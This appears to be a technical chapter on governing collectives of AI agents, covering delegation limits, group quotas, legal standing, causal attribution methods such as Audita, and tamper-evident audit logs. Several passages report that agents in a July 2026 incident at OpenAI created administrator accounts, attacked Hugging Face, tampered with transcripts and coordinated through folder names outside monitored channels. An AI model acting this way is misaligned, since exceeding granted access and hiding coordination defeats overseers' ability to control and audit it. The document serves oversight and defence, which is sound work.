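
### Delegation, one hop at a time

*Delegation* means that one agent passes a task, and some of its permissions, to another. Suppose Ana is organising a conference and gives a planning agent €5,000 to arrange the speakers' travel by Friday. The planning agent hands the hotels to a hotel agent, with a limit of €3,000. The hotel agent has a payment agent pay one hotel up to €800 within the next hour. At each hop the permissions should shrink or stay the same:

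payment agent's permissions ⊆ hotel agent's ⊆ planning agent's ⊆ Ana's

Otsuka and colleagues call this *scope attenuation*. A suitable token would include the names of both Ana and the agent as well as the limits. Under the "on-behalf-of" method from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, the planning agent exchanges Ana's token and its own credential for a new token that lists Ana and the agent in separate fields. The hotel's booking system can then record that the agent acted for Ana, whereas it would have recorded only Ana if the agent had used her password.

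This works for one hop. With several hops, a service has to verify the whole chain, but no widely deployed token format contains a chain that the service could check. Services also describe permissions in different terms. One may have "pay up to €800 to this hotel" where another has only "may make payments", and software can't reliably judge which is narrower. Wei and Xiong describe how a restriction disappears when a permission is translated from one set of terms to another. "Send this summary to Alice" becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid, so every check succeeds even if the recipient isn't Alice.

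Narrowing permissions correctly at every hop doesn't limit total spending. The planning agent, which has a €5,000 limit, could authorize the hotel agent to spend €3,000 and a flight agent to spend another €3,000. Both hops are valid because each limit is below €5,000, but together the two agents can spend €6,000.

If Ana authorizes an agent on Monday to pay for a conference, her consent may be out of date by Thursday. The conference may have moved, her budget may have shrunk, or the planning agent may have read a malicious web page. A well-designed payment service therefore checks again, just before it pays, that Ana's authority is still valid, that the payment belongs to the task, and that enough money remains.

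For large payments, the service could ask Ana herself. A protocol called CIBA sends a request to her phone, so she doesn't have to be logged in anywhere. But if thirty agents each request approval ten times a day, she will receive 300 requests a day. NIST warns that people who get this many requests start to approve everything by reflex, much as some users approve a malicious log-in after repeated prompts. One remedy it mentions is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a set of planned actions at once. This reduces the number of prompts, but the person has to decide before the agent has read anything.

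In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Many agents in a collective could become confused deputies, using their own permissions on behalf of agents that lack them. If a payroll agent may read salaries and a planning agent may not, the planning agent can ask the payroll agent for a summary. The log will show the payroll agent reading files it is allowed to read. To prevent this, the payroll agent should act only when both its own permissions and those behind the request allow it. Otsuka and colleagues describe an addendum in which Singapore's Cyber Security Agency goes further, prohibiting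 agents from delegating privileges to one another without explicit authorisation.

The overlap rule is hard to apply when an agent serves several people. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South) gives this case a separate example. A team's shared assistant may have access to everything that any member can see. If it applies the overlap of all members' permissions, it will be nearly useless in a team with mixed permissions. If it applies the permissions of whoever is asking, it has to keep what it learned from one member out of its answers to another, and a language model can't guarantee that.

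A sub-agent can keep working after the agent that started it has been stopped. Suppose the planning agent starts a hotel agent at 11:58 with a token that lasts an hour, and Ana stops the planning agent at 12:00. The hotel agent can keep booking until 12:58. Many services verify a token without contacting the server that issued it, so they may keep accepting it after Ana has withdrawn her permission. If the hotel agent can obtain new tokens for agents it starts, the work can continue indefinitely.

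A *lease* limits this. Each sub-agent's permission lasts, say, five minutes and renews only while the parent is running and in good standing. After Ana stops the planning agent, the others lose permission within five minutes, as long as no sub-agent's lease outlasts its parent's. However, a brief network fault can interrupt legitimate work. Leases also work only if every credential has a parent, so agents that find a stray password or create their own administrator accounts, as the July 2026 agents did, escape them. Nor can a lease undo what an agent has already done. Wei and Xiong note that withdrawing access to information does not recall what has already gone out.

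### A limit on the whole group

Suppose a company has 50 agents that prepare reports for its clients. Some reports need up to 150 customer records, so the owner allows each agent to export 200 a day. The owner assumes that the agents will rarely all be busy, and intends to allow no more than about 1,000 records a day in total. One day a malicious instruction spreads among the agents, and each exports its full 200. Together they export 10,000 records, ten times what the owner intended, without any agent breaking a rule. Wei and Xiong make the same point with a smaller example: "two agents each permitted one purchase will buy two".

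One counter for the group makes more sense than dividing the 1,000 records equally, because 20 per agent is too few for most reports. Each agent checks the counter before it exports, and the owner can also keep the individual limit of 200.

A simple counter fails when agents act at the same time. Suppose the group has exported 900 of the 1,000 records it is allowed, and all 50 agents check the counter at the same instant. Each finds 100 left and exports 100. The group has now exported 900 + 50 × 100 = 5,900 records.

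The remedy is an *atomic reservation*, which checks the counter and deducts from it in one indivisible step. The first agent reserves the last 100 records, and the other 49 requests fail. Wei and Xiong prove that these reservations keep a group within its limit however many agents act at once, provided the step really is indivisible. They have specified the design but not yet measured it in use.

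If an agent reserves 100 records from the group's allowance for an export and then crashes, it may be unclear whether the export went through. Returning the 100 to the pool could allow the group to exceed its limit, so it is safer to count them as used until someone checks. An export and its retries need the same reference number, or the system will count one export twice. A single faulty agent can also use up the whole allowance in the morning and stop the other 49 from working, which is another reason to keep individual limits.

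Where exports are counted matters more than these details. A counter that covers only agents on a membership list misses any agent not on the list. A counter at the gateway through which all the company's exports pass covers every agent, including any that started a minute ago or belong to a group nobody knows about. A limit at the gateway also stays the same as agents are added, whereas with individual quotas ten more agents would raise the total allowed by 2,000 records.

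Such a limit works only for things that add up, like money, records or requests. It would not have protected the patient who was identified from three individually harmless facts. It also requires one party to control the gateway. If 50 companies each buy 200 records from a data broker and pool them, only the broker could enforce a limit on the total, and only if it knew that the buyers were connected.

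### What an owner can control in each tier

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, distinguish three tiers: *singular governance* (one organisation), *federated governance* (several organisations under agreed rules) and *open environments* (no central authority). A deployment's tier depends on the minimum shared governance that one can assume among its agents. Each successive tier adds risks to those of the previous one, and an individual owner has less power to remedy them.

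| Tier | Example | What an owner can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own claims-processing agents | Identify every instance, limit the group's total, read all the logs, close channels and stop every agent | Protecting outsiders whom the agents may affect |
| Federated governance | Several companies' agents on one trading platform | Limit and stop its own agents, refuse a request, or leave the platform | Common identifiers, shared logs, and suspending another company's agent |
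| Open environments | A purchasing agent that deals with strangers' agents online | Restrict what its own agent may reach, spend and disclose | Finding out who the other agents are, and stopping them |

The tiers depend on the *least* shared governance, so one outside agent is enough to change the tier. An insurer that connects a repair shop's agent to its claims system no longer controls the whole collective, even if its own 49 agents don't change. It can cut the connection, but it can't inspect the shop's logs or stop the shop's sub-agents unless the contract allows it.

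Federated groups can agree on who has these powers. The platform could issue the group identifier, keep the membership list and suspend any member. Reid and colleagues warn that new failures come from conflicting incentives. For example, a company that profits from its agent's misbehavior may be slow to report it, and a platform that earns a fee on every trade may be slow to suspend anyone.

In an open environment, an owner's main choice is how much to expose. The owner can restrict its agent's scope, for example by letting it buy only from listed sellers, up to a fixed amount, with no access to private files. This limits the damage even if every other agent belongs to one attacker, but it also gives up much of the benefit of a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues treat agents with a wider scope as a separate setting, which depends on many bodies each governing a part. They identify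 who can act on each risk, but some risks fall to no existing party.

Even when a single owner governs all the agents, it can fail to notice that they have formed a group, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The dispute over legal standing

One proposal is to give AI agents legal status so that they can be held responsible when a group of them causes harm. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. It also suggested a public register linking each robot's number to a compensation fund. With such a register, the robots could be counted and victims would know where to claim.

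Some places already have a legal form for groups. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that run partly or wholly on software, to register as limited liability companies. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that even ordinary US company law would let a founder set up a company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. Other lawyers dispute this.

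The case for a legal form is stronger for a collective than for a single agent, because instances start and stop by the thousand and their owners may be in several countries. A registered entity would persist while its members changed. It could hold insurance and own the group's permissions, and a victim could sue it without first working out which of 1,200 agents did what.

Critics object that making a collective of agents a legal person would shield the people behind it. *Of, for, and by the people* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) argues that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability, and that such a person might be impossible to hold to account. A group of agents can't go to prison, and if it has no money, a judgment against it is worthless. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human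 responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026).

One option in the European Parliament's 2017 proposal would have limited the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. An owner could have paid a fixed contribution and left any larger loss with the victim. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its position and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

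Defenders can reply that ordinary companies also shield their owners, and that the law deals with this through compulsory insurance, directors' duties and, in extreme cases, making the owners pay. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the new entity would be liable instead of the people behind it or alongside them. If it were liable instead of them, operators would have a reason to put their riskiest agents into the entity with the least money. Making both liable would answer most of the shielding objection, but it would also remove much of the entity's appeal to owners.

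Courts can sometimes hold a group liable even if it never registered as a legal entity. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued one such group, Ooki DAO, whose members voted with crypto tokens. The Commission alleged that its founders had adopted this structure to escape enforcement. In 2023 a federal court held that the DAO counted as a "person" under the law on commodities trading and ordered it to pay about $640,000. Like the rule that treats investors acting together as one person, the ruling applied only for the purposes of one statute. It also concerned a group of people, whereas if a group consisted only of AI agents, the court would have to find whoever ran them.

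A security standard can avoid deciding whether an AI agent is a person, because the duties it imposes fall on people and companies. A car must be registered and inspected, and it can be impounded, but its owner pays the bill. The EU's AI Act is broadly similar. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal definition of "agent" and regulates AI systems by placing duties on those who provide and deploy them. The paper recommends that a provider start with an inventory of what its agent does, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This inventory doesn't depend on whether the agent is a person, and one for a collective would need only a few more columns.

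Otsuka and colleagues object that the Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority, and that no country has a liability framework for autonomous agents. But this gap is in the rules for dividing responsibility after harm, and giving a collective legal standing would fill it only if the law also settled what the owners still owed.

An identifier, a membership list, a limit on the total and a way to stop the group all work even if the group has no legal standing. Someone must still answer for them, and in a planned group that can be a named owner. In an unplanned group, each operator is answerable for the agents it runs, even if it doesn't know about the others. OpenAI shut down the July 2026 agents without anyone having to settle their legal status.

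## Attributing a collective's act to agents and owners

An operator can be answerable for its agents without knowing which of them did the damage, or why. Suppose a laboratory's purchasing agent orders 5,000 litres of a solvent that the laboratory already has in stock. An investigator can ask four separate questions about the order:

- Which instance acted?
- Which messages or files caused it to act?
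- Which model or design disposed it to act that way?
- Which principal answers for it?

Evidence can be strong at one of these levels of attribution and missing at the others. The order carries the credential of instance 212, so the acting instance is clear. That instance placed the order because an inventory agent reported a stock of zero, and the inventory agent had read that figure in a spreadsheet that eleven agents can edit. If the spreadsheet keeps no edit history, investigators cannot trace the influence any further back.

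The investigator can test disposition by giving the same message to 100 fresh copies of the purchasing agent. If 95 place the order, the design lacks a check and replacing instance 212 will not help. If only two do, something in instance 212's own context probably made the difference. These results do not determine who pays, because the laboratory authorised the agent, but a vendor may have designed it and another company may run the spreadsheet.

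The investigation of the July 2026 attack was similarly uneven. METR estimated from a sample of 100 messages that it had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the main board's activity, and it knew that most of them ran on one internal model. But identifying the model did not explain its behaviour. METR could not run the model, which OpenAI had locked away, and how training had produced the behaviour was outside its remit. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

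### Why naming one culprit can fail

Under the usual test of causation, an agent's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test works for a single faulty order but fails in three situations that are common in groups.

Causes can be redundant. If two agents each send a command that is enough to start a machine, the machine would have started even if only one of them had sent a command, so neither agent counts as a cause under the but-for test.

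One cause can also pre-empt another. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy doesn't count as a cause under the test, even though she broke it. Blaming everyone who threw a rock would wrongly include Billy.

The cause can also be an omission. If a supervising agent should have sent a halt command and didn't, the log has no entry that the investigator can cite as the cause.

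### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper that first appeared in 2003, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on one party's act. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

and a party that is not a cause at all has degree 0.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the candidate's six voters could have reversed the result by switching, with no other vote changed, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before one more switch could reverse the result, so *k* = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

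Suppose 700 agents attack a server, and any one of them would have succeeded alone. One agent's act is decisive only if the other 699 stay out, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/700. If we treat the 700 as one party, its degree is 1, because removing the group is enough to prevent the attack. An assessor who looked only at individual agents would see 700 negligible contributions and miss that the group was fully responsible.

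If the attack takes at least *m* of the 700 agents, each agent's degree is 1/(701 − *m*). The degree therefore measures how hard it would have been to carry out the attack without a particular agent. An operator can easily manipulate it by running more copies. When any one copy is enough for the attack, running 1,000 copies instead of ten reduces each copy's degree from 1/10 to 1/1,000. A rule that ignored agents below some threshold would therefore reward operators for running more of them.

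The measure gives the right result in the bottle example if the causal model includes whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's degree of responsibility is then 0, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows the far-fetched case in which Billy throws and misses. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

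Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given what a party knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An agent that forwards a file with a hidden malicious instruction may likewise have a high degree of responsibility but a low degree of blame. A court might instead ask what the party *should* have known, as with a doctor who overlooks a well-documented side effect. Neither measure accounts for intentions, so neither is enough to determine moral responsibility.

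### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed another measure in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that the parties join one at a time in a random order. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a party's *Shapley value* is the probability that its arrival is the one that brings the outcome about:

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

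Here *n* is the number of parties, the sum covers every set *S* of parties that excludes *i*, and *v* is 1 if a set is enough to cause the outcome and 0 if it isn't. In the election rows below, only the winning voters are parties.

| Case | Each party's degree of responsibility | Each party's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 |
| An 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Any one of 700 agents is enough | 1/700 | 1/700 |
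| The attack takes 100 of the 700 | 1/601 | 1/700 |
| The attack takes all 700 | 1 | 1/700 |

Shapley values add up to 1, which makes them suitable for dividing a bill, whereas degrees of responsibility don't have to (the six voters in the 6–5 vote have a total of 6). But Shapley values cannot distinguish a group in which every agent was indispensable from one in which no single agent was needed. The difference matters for security because stopping any one agent in the first group would have stopped the attack, while stopping 699 agents in the second would not have.

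Both measures depend on who counts as a party. Suppose one company runs 650 of the 700 agents, another runs 50, and any one agent is enough to cause the outcome. If the companies are the parties, each company's degree of responsibility and Shapley value are both 1/2. If the agents are the parties, adding up their Shapley values by company gives the first company 93% and the second 7%.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a similar example, in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If each must cast its votes as a block, the smaller voter is not a cause. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if that voter had one vote and the other had 1,000. An assessor therefore has to choose and state the parties and the possible alternatives before calculating anything.

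### Many hands and responsibility voids

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the *problem of many hands*. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after mistakes by several people and organisations.

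In those cases, people are responsible but hard to identify. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use *responsibility void* for a harder case, in which no member of a group is individually responsible for what the group did. Philip Pettit has shown how a voting procedure can produce something similar, and the procedure is easy to reproduce with agents.

Suppose three agents vote on whether to release a patient's file. The rule requires the patient's consent, an anonymised file and an authorised recipient, and the software takes a majority vote on each condition. One agent votes no on consent, another on anonymisation, and the third on the recipient. Each agent would refuse if it decided alone, but every condition passes 2–1, so the software releases the file.

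Each "yes" vote was decisive, so each has a degree of causal responsibility of 1. But no agent wanted the release, and each may have judged honestly from what it had read. The fault is in the voting procedure, and the person who chose that procedure can be held responsible for it.

Many apparent voids among AI agents probably disappear once designers and operators count as parties. A void is more likely to remain when agents from several companies fall into a harmful pattern that nobody designed. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a *responsibility gap* can arise even with a single operator, because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. The law can close that gap by making someone liable regardless of fault, as Nissenbaum recommended for software, although this determines who pays without explaining why the event happened.

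### How well software finds the responsible agent

Agents' logs are often too long for people to read, so researchers have tried to automate attribution. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs from teams of agents that failed at a task. Human experts marked the decisive error in each log and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best results from that time were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

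| Result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best in 2025, on Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA (2026), on Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA (2026), on Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA (2026), on part of Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| CoLFA (2026), on LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects, and predicts which correction would have turned failure into success. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the one to correct. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result through handoffs between agents and repeated pieces of text, which also reduces the computation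 needed.

The jump to 80.3% comes more from the test than from the method. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each log in Who&When Pro comes from a successful run that failed after one controlled error was inserted, so every log has a single cause of failure by construction. Deng and colleagues also simply gave a model the whole log and asked for the error. With the same model, this found the right step in 69.7% of the Pro logs but only 17.9% of the original ones.

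Scores fall sharply on long logs. The runs in LongRCA average 156 steps, and CoLFA's best result on them was 23.6% for finding the exact step and 36.2% for coming within five steps of it. Its guesses were off by 35 steps on average. The logs of a large incident can be far longer than these runs.

Naming the right agent is weak evidence that a method has identified what went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, named the right agent in 59.8% of the logs from hand-built teams but the right step in only 6.9%. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a simple program that checked those logs for error messages, repetition and drift from the task was as good as GPT-4o at naming the step and better at naming the agent. GPT-4o did better than the program on logs from automatically generated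 teams.

The experts' labels are also open to dispute. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

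In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated how good language models are at attribution. That probably explains part of the models' low scores. But even when they compared the models' rankings of steps with those of all three experts, the best single model scored 0.44 out of 1 on hand-built teams, against 0.13 for a random ranking. An automated finding is a good lead for an investigator, but it is far from proof.

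### Audita: attribution from a signed record

All these methods assume that the log is genuine. But some agents tampered with their own transcripts in July 2026, and companies in a dispute over an accident would have reason to doubt one another's logs. Du and Chen designed Audita to attribute acts in a way that hostile parties could check. Suppose a planning agent tells a robot arm to move, a checking agent fails to send a halt, and the arm hits a worker.

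Attribution begins with records made before the accident. Every message carries its author's cryptographic signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and the effect its author intends. By citing the planning agent's message, the sender of the next command admits that the message led to the command. The system rejects commands that cite no earlier message, and recipients confirm receipt of every message.

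At regular intervals, a recorder publishes a single digital fingerprint computed from all the messages in that period and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the fingerprints that the operator, vendor, insurer and regulator already hold.

After the accident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that became true at a certain time, such as the arm coming too close to a person. Audita follows the citations backwards from that condition and applies a production test, which drops any command whose effect never reached the harm. For example, the test drops a second command to move the arm if it arrived while the arm was locked, much as it drops Billy's rock.

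Next, Audita looks for the smallest sets of acts and omissions without which the harm would not have happened, and grades them by degree of responsibility. If two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm, each gets 1/2. The missing halt can also get a grade if someone had registered a duty to send it.

Finally, Audita replays the incident without the suspected cause, and reports that cause only if the harm becomes less likely by a set margin. One replay is enough if the software reproduces events exactly, but otherwise Audita needs many. For example, if the margin is 10 percentage points and removing a command lowers the rate of harm in the replays by 50 points, Du and Chen's formula requires about 55 replays with the command and 55 without it for 95% confidence.

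The verdict records breach of duty and causation separately, so it can show that an agent broke a rule but the breach had no effect, or that an agent helped cause the harm while following every rule.

#### Results

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, and introduced some of the faults themselves. They measured each method's error as the distance between its allocation of responsibility and the true one. The error was 0.589 for a language-model judge, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't see the correct answers. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that combined the others' answers shared responsibility with the agent that had made the mistake, so naming only one agent would have left out the other.

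They also built CulpaBench, a set of over 1,000 simulated incidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's error was zero on all five main types, while the best language-model judge averaged 0.303. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame, but the judges named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

These comparisons favour Audita because the "true" allocation uses the same degree of responsibility and idea of duty as Audita. The perfect score is good evidence that the program calculates what it is meant to, but not that this allocation is the right one. The incidents are also simulated. On the original Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about the same as ordinary judges running on the same model.

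The tampering tests are more persuasive. Forged messages shifted blame to an innocent party in all 450 attempts with an unsigned copy of the record, but changed nothing with the signed record. Deleting messages made the verdict less precise, but the range Audita reported always included the true value.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Du and Chen prove five main results. In plain words:

- Audita never finds an agent culpable if that agent's own recorded conduct met its duties.
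- If insiders rig events so that a rule-following agent becomes a real cause of harm, the record is enough to identify them and grade their part in it.
- Destroying evidence leaves a marked gap, and cannot make a guilty party look innocent.
- No test based only on the record can clear everyone who followed the rules and also catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm, because honest mistakes do both.
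- Nobody can use the finding against such insiders to frame someone else in turn.

The insiders in the second result can implicate a colleague without forging anything. One of them can adopt a policy of issuing a harmful command only after a particular colleague sends a message, and cite that message when issuing the command. The colleague is then a genuine cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 such attacks. The victim became fully involved in the harm every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable.

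The guarantees depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. An operator that writes few duties for its agents will rarely find those agents at fault.

#### Three assumptions

The guarantees also depend on three assumptions. The first is that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, with the same model and settings. Du and Chen had to run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several at once changes how the server rounds numbers. Most companies rent their models from a provider, so they could get only the statistical version of the guarantees.

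The second is that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. Audita cannot detect any influence outside it. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the channel, 0.157 of the responsibility went unattributed, though none of it was assigned to an innocent party. A system like Audita that recorded only the official messages between the July 2026 agents would have had almost nothing to analyse, because the agents communicated through folder names.

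The third is that nobody steals a signing key, since Audita would attribute the thief's acts to the key's owner.

The search for causes also becomes impractically slow as the number of candidate causes grows. It took about one second with eight candidates and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days. An analyst can work out a simple case of 700 interchangeable agents by hand, but not one in which hundreds of agents did different things.

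### What a standard can ask for

Given these limits, a standard cannot sensibly require every investigation to end with a named agent. It can require the investigator to report which levels of attribution the evidence supports, and how strongly. For the solvent order, a report might look like this:

| Level | Finding | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Instance 212 placed the order | Low, if no other agent had its key |
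| Influence | A false stock figure prompted it; the author is unknown | The order disappeared in 48 of 50 replays with the correct figure |
| Disposition | The design lets the agent order without checking stock | 95 of 100 fresh copies placed the same order |
| Principal | The laboratory answers for the order | Its contract with the vendor may shift some of the cost |

When evidence is missing, a report should widen the range of its finding instead of ignoring the gap. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each issuer has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If someone deletes one command, Audita gives the other issuer a range from 1/2 to 1, because the surviving record no longer rules out that this issuer acted alone. A report that relies on an automated method should also give the method's error rate on logs of similar length. A score of 80% on short runs with one planted error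 is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a week of activity by hundreds of agents.

"No individual culprit" should be a permitted finding. If the form requires investigators to name a responsible agent, they will name one, as the language-model judges did even when they could have named none. The finding should require positive evidence, for example that every agent met its duties, or that removing any one of them would have made no difference. An investigator's inability to identify a culprit is not enough.

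A report on a collective's act should assign responsibility to the group as well as to each agent. For the 700 interchangeable attackers, a complete report would give each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/700, give the group a degree of 1, and name the operator or operators that must answer for the attack.

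## Auditing a collective

An auditor of one agent starts with that agent's log and a list of requirements, but an auditor of a group first has to find out which logs to collect. To do this, the auditor must establish which agents were in the group, what channels they used, how they divided the work, and whether the record is complete.

Suppose twelve agents each buy four concert tickets, the most that the seller allows per customer. A thirteenth agent buys none, but it has used a shared calendar to post a way to skip the queue and a list of who should take which seats. An auditor who collects transcripts only from the agents that bought tickets will miss the organiser's. The calendar's edit history would show the organiser's posts, but the auditor would need to know that the agents used the calendar to communicate.

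### What to record

| Record | What it helps establish | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identities, with start and stop times | Who could have taken part | Several instances share one credential |
| Messages, with sender and recipient | Direct influence | Short messages make little sense without their context |
| Writes to shared storage, and reads from it | Influence without messages | Many services log writes but not reads |
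| Delegations | How the agents divided the work | Each agent knows only who called it last |
| Resets, crashes and other interruptions | Whether anything is missing | A reset can erase the log of what came before it |

An auditor can use these records to build an *interaction graph*, which shows which agents may have influenced which others, through what channel and when. If agent 13 wrote the calendar entry at 08:55, and agent 4 read it at 08:57 and bought tickets at 09:00, the auditor draws an arrow from agent 13 to agent 4 and labels it "calendar, 08:57". Twelve arrows lead away from agent 13 and none lead to it, so it was probably the organiser. The arrow to agent 4 shows only that agent 4 had the information. The auditor needs a replay or another test of causation, such as Audita's, to show that the entry changed what agent 4 did.

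Today's protocols make delegations between agents hard to reconstruct. Lotfi and colleagues explain that Agent2Agent does not pass identity along a chain of delegation. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, C's log names only B. The protocol also lets agents share a conversation history that has no owner, so any authenticated agent that obtains the history's identifier can join the conversation. An auditor therefore can't assume that only the intended agents took part.

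### What a tamper-evident log proves

Agents, operators and intruders can all have reasons to change a log after the fact. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. The logging software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry *i* = *H*(entry *i*, fingerprint of entry *i* − 1)

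If someone rewrites entry 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. A forger who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the operator also has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside witness, whose copy the forger can't alter.

A *Merkle tree* lets an auditor check one entry faster than a hash chain, which can require recomputing everything after that entry. The software combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the *root*, remains. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the operator supplies the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level, which comes to 21 fingerprints for 1.2 million entries. The auditor sees none of the other entries, which is useful when they are confidential. A similar short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it.

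A valid proof shows that the entry existed in this form when the witness received the root. The entry could still be false, the software could have failed to log other events, and the agent named in the entry might not have written it. The proof also can't reveal changes made before the operator sends the root. If the operator sends a root every hour, an agent with access to the log has up to an hour to edit its latest entries.

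A perfectly preserved record can also cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a provider that fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the provider's software had read exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit, so those fingerprints may cover only the beginning of a file. Signing the records would not reveal this. The paper proposes that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it leaves out and why.

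For a group of agents, that statement should list the channels the log covers. With a complete log of official messages, an auditor can rule out an attack planned in those messages, but not one planned through another channel.

A witnessed log would have helped show whether agents altered their message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July 2026. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster that ran Artifactory. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. It thinks alterations were unlikely but couldn't rule them out. If an outside witness had held a root of the log from 13 July, anyone could have checked whether the messages posted up to then had been changed.

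### How METR and Redwood investigated the July attack

On 29 July METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the attack, and their three investigators began work that evening. They had planned to spend two days on site but needed six, over three visits, largely because the first sets of records were incomplete.

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

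For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs that had touched the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew 100 new messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the set. METR based its estimate of well over 95% on this result, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a figure close to 95%.

This is a good test because it compares records made by two different systems. Financial auditors do something similar when they pick delivery notes in a warehouse and check that each one appears in the accounts. But a test that starts from the board's messages can't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR found agents sharing files through outside services, and it believes these channels carried a small minority of the communication.

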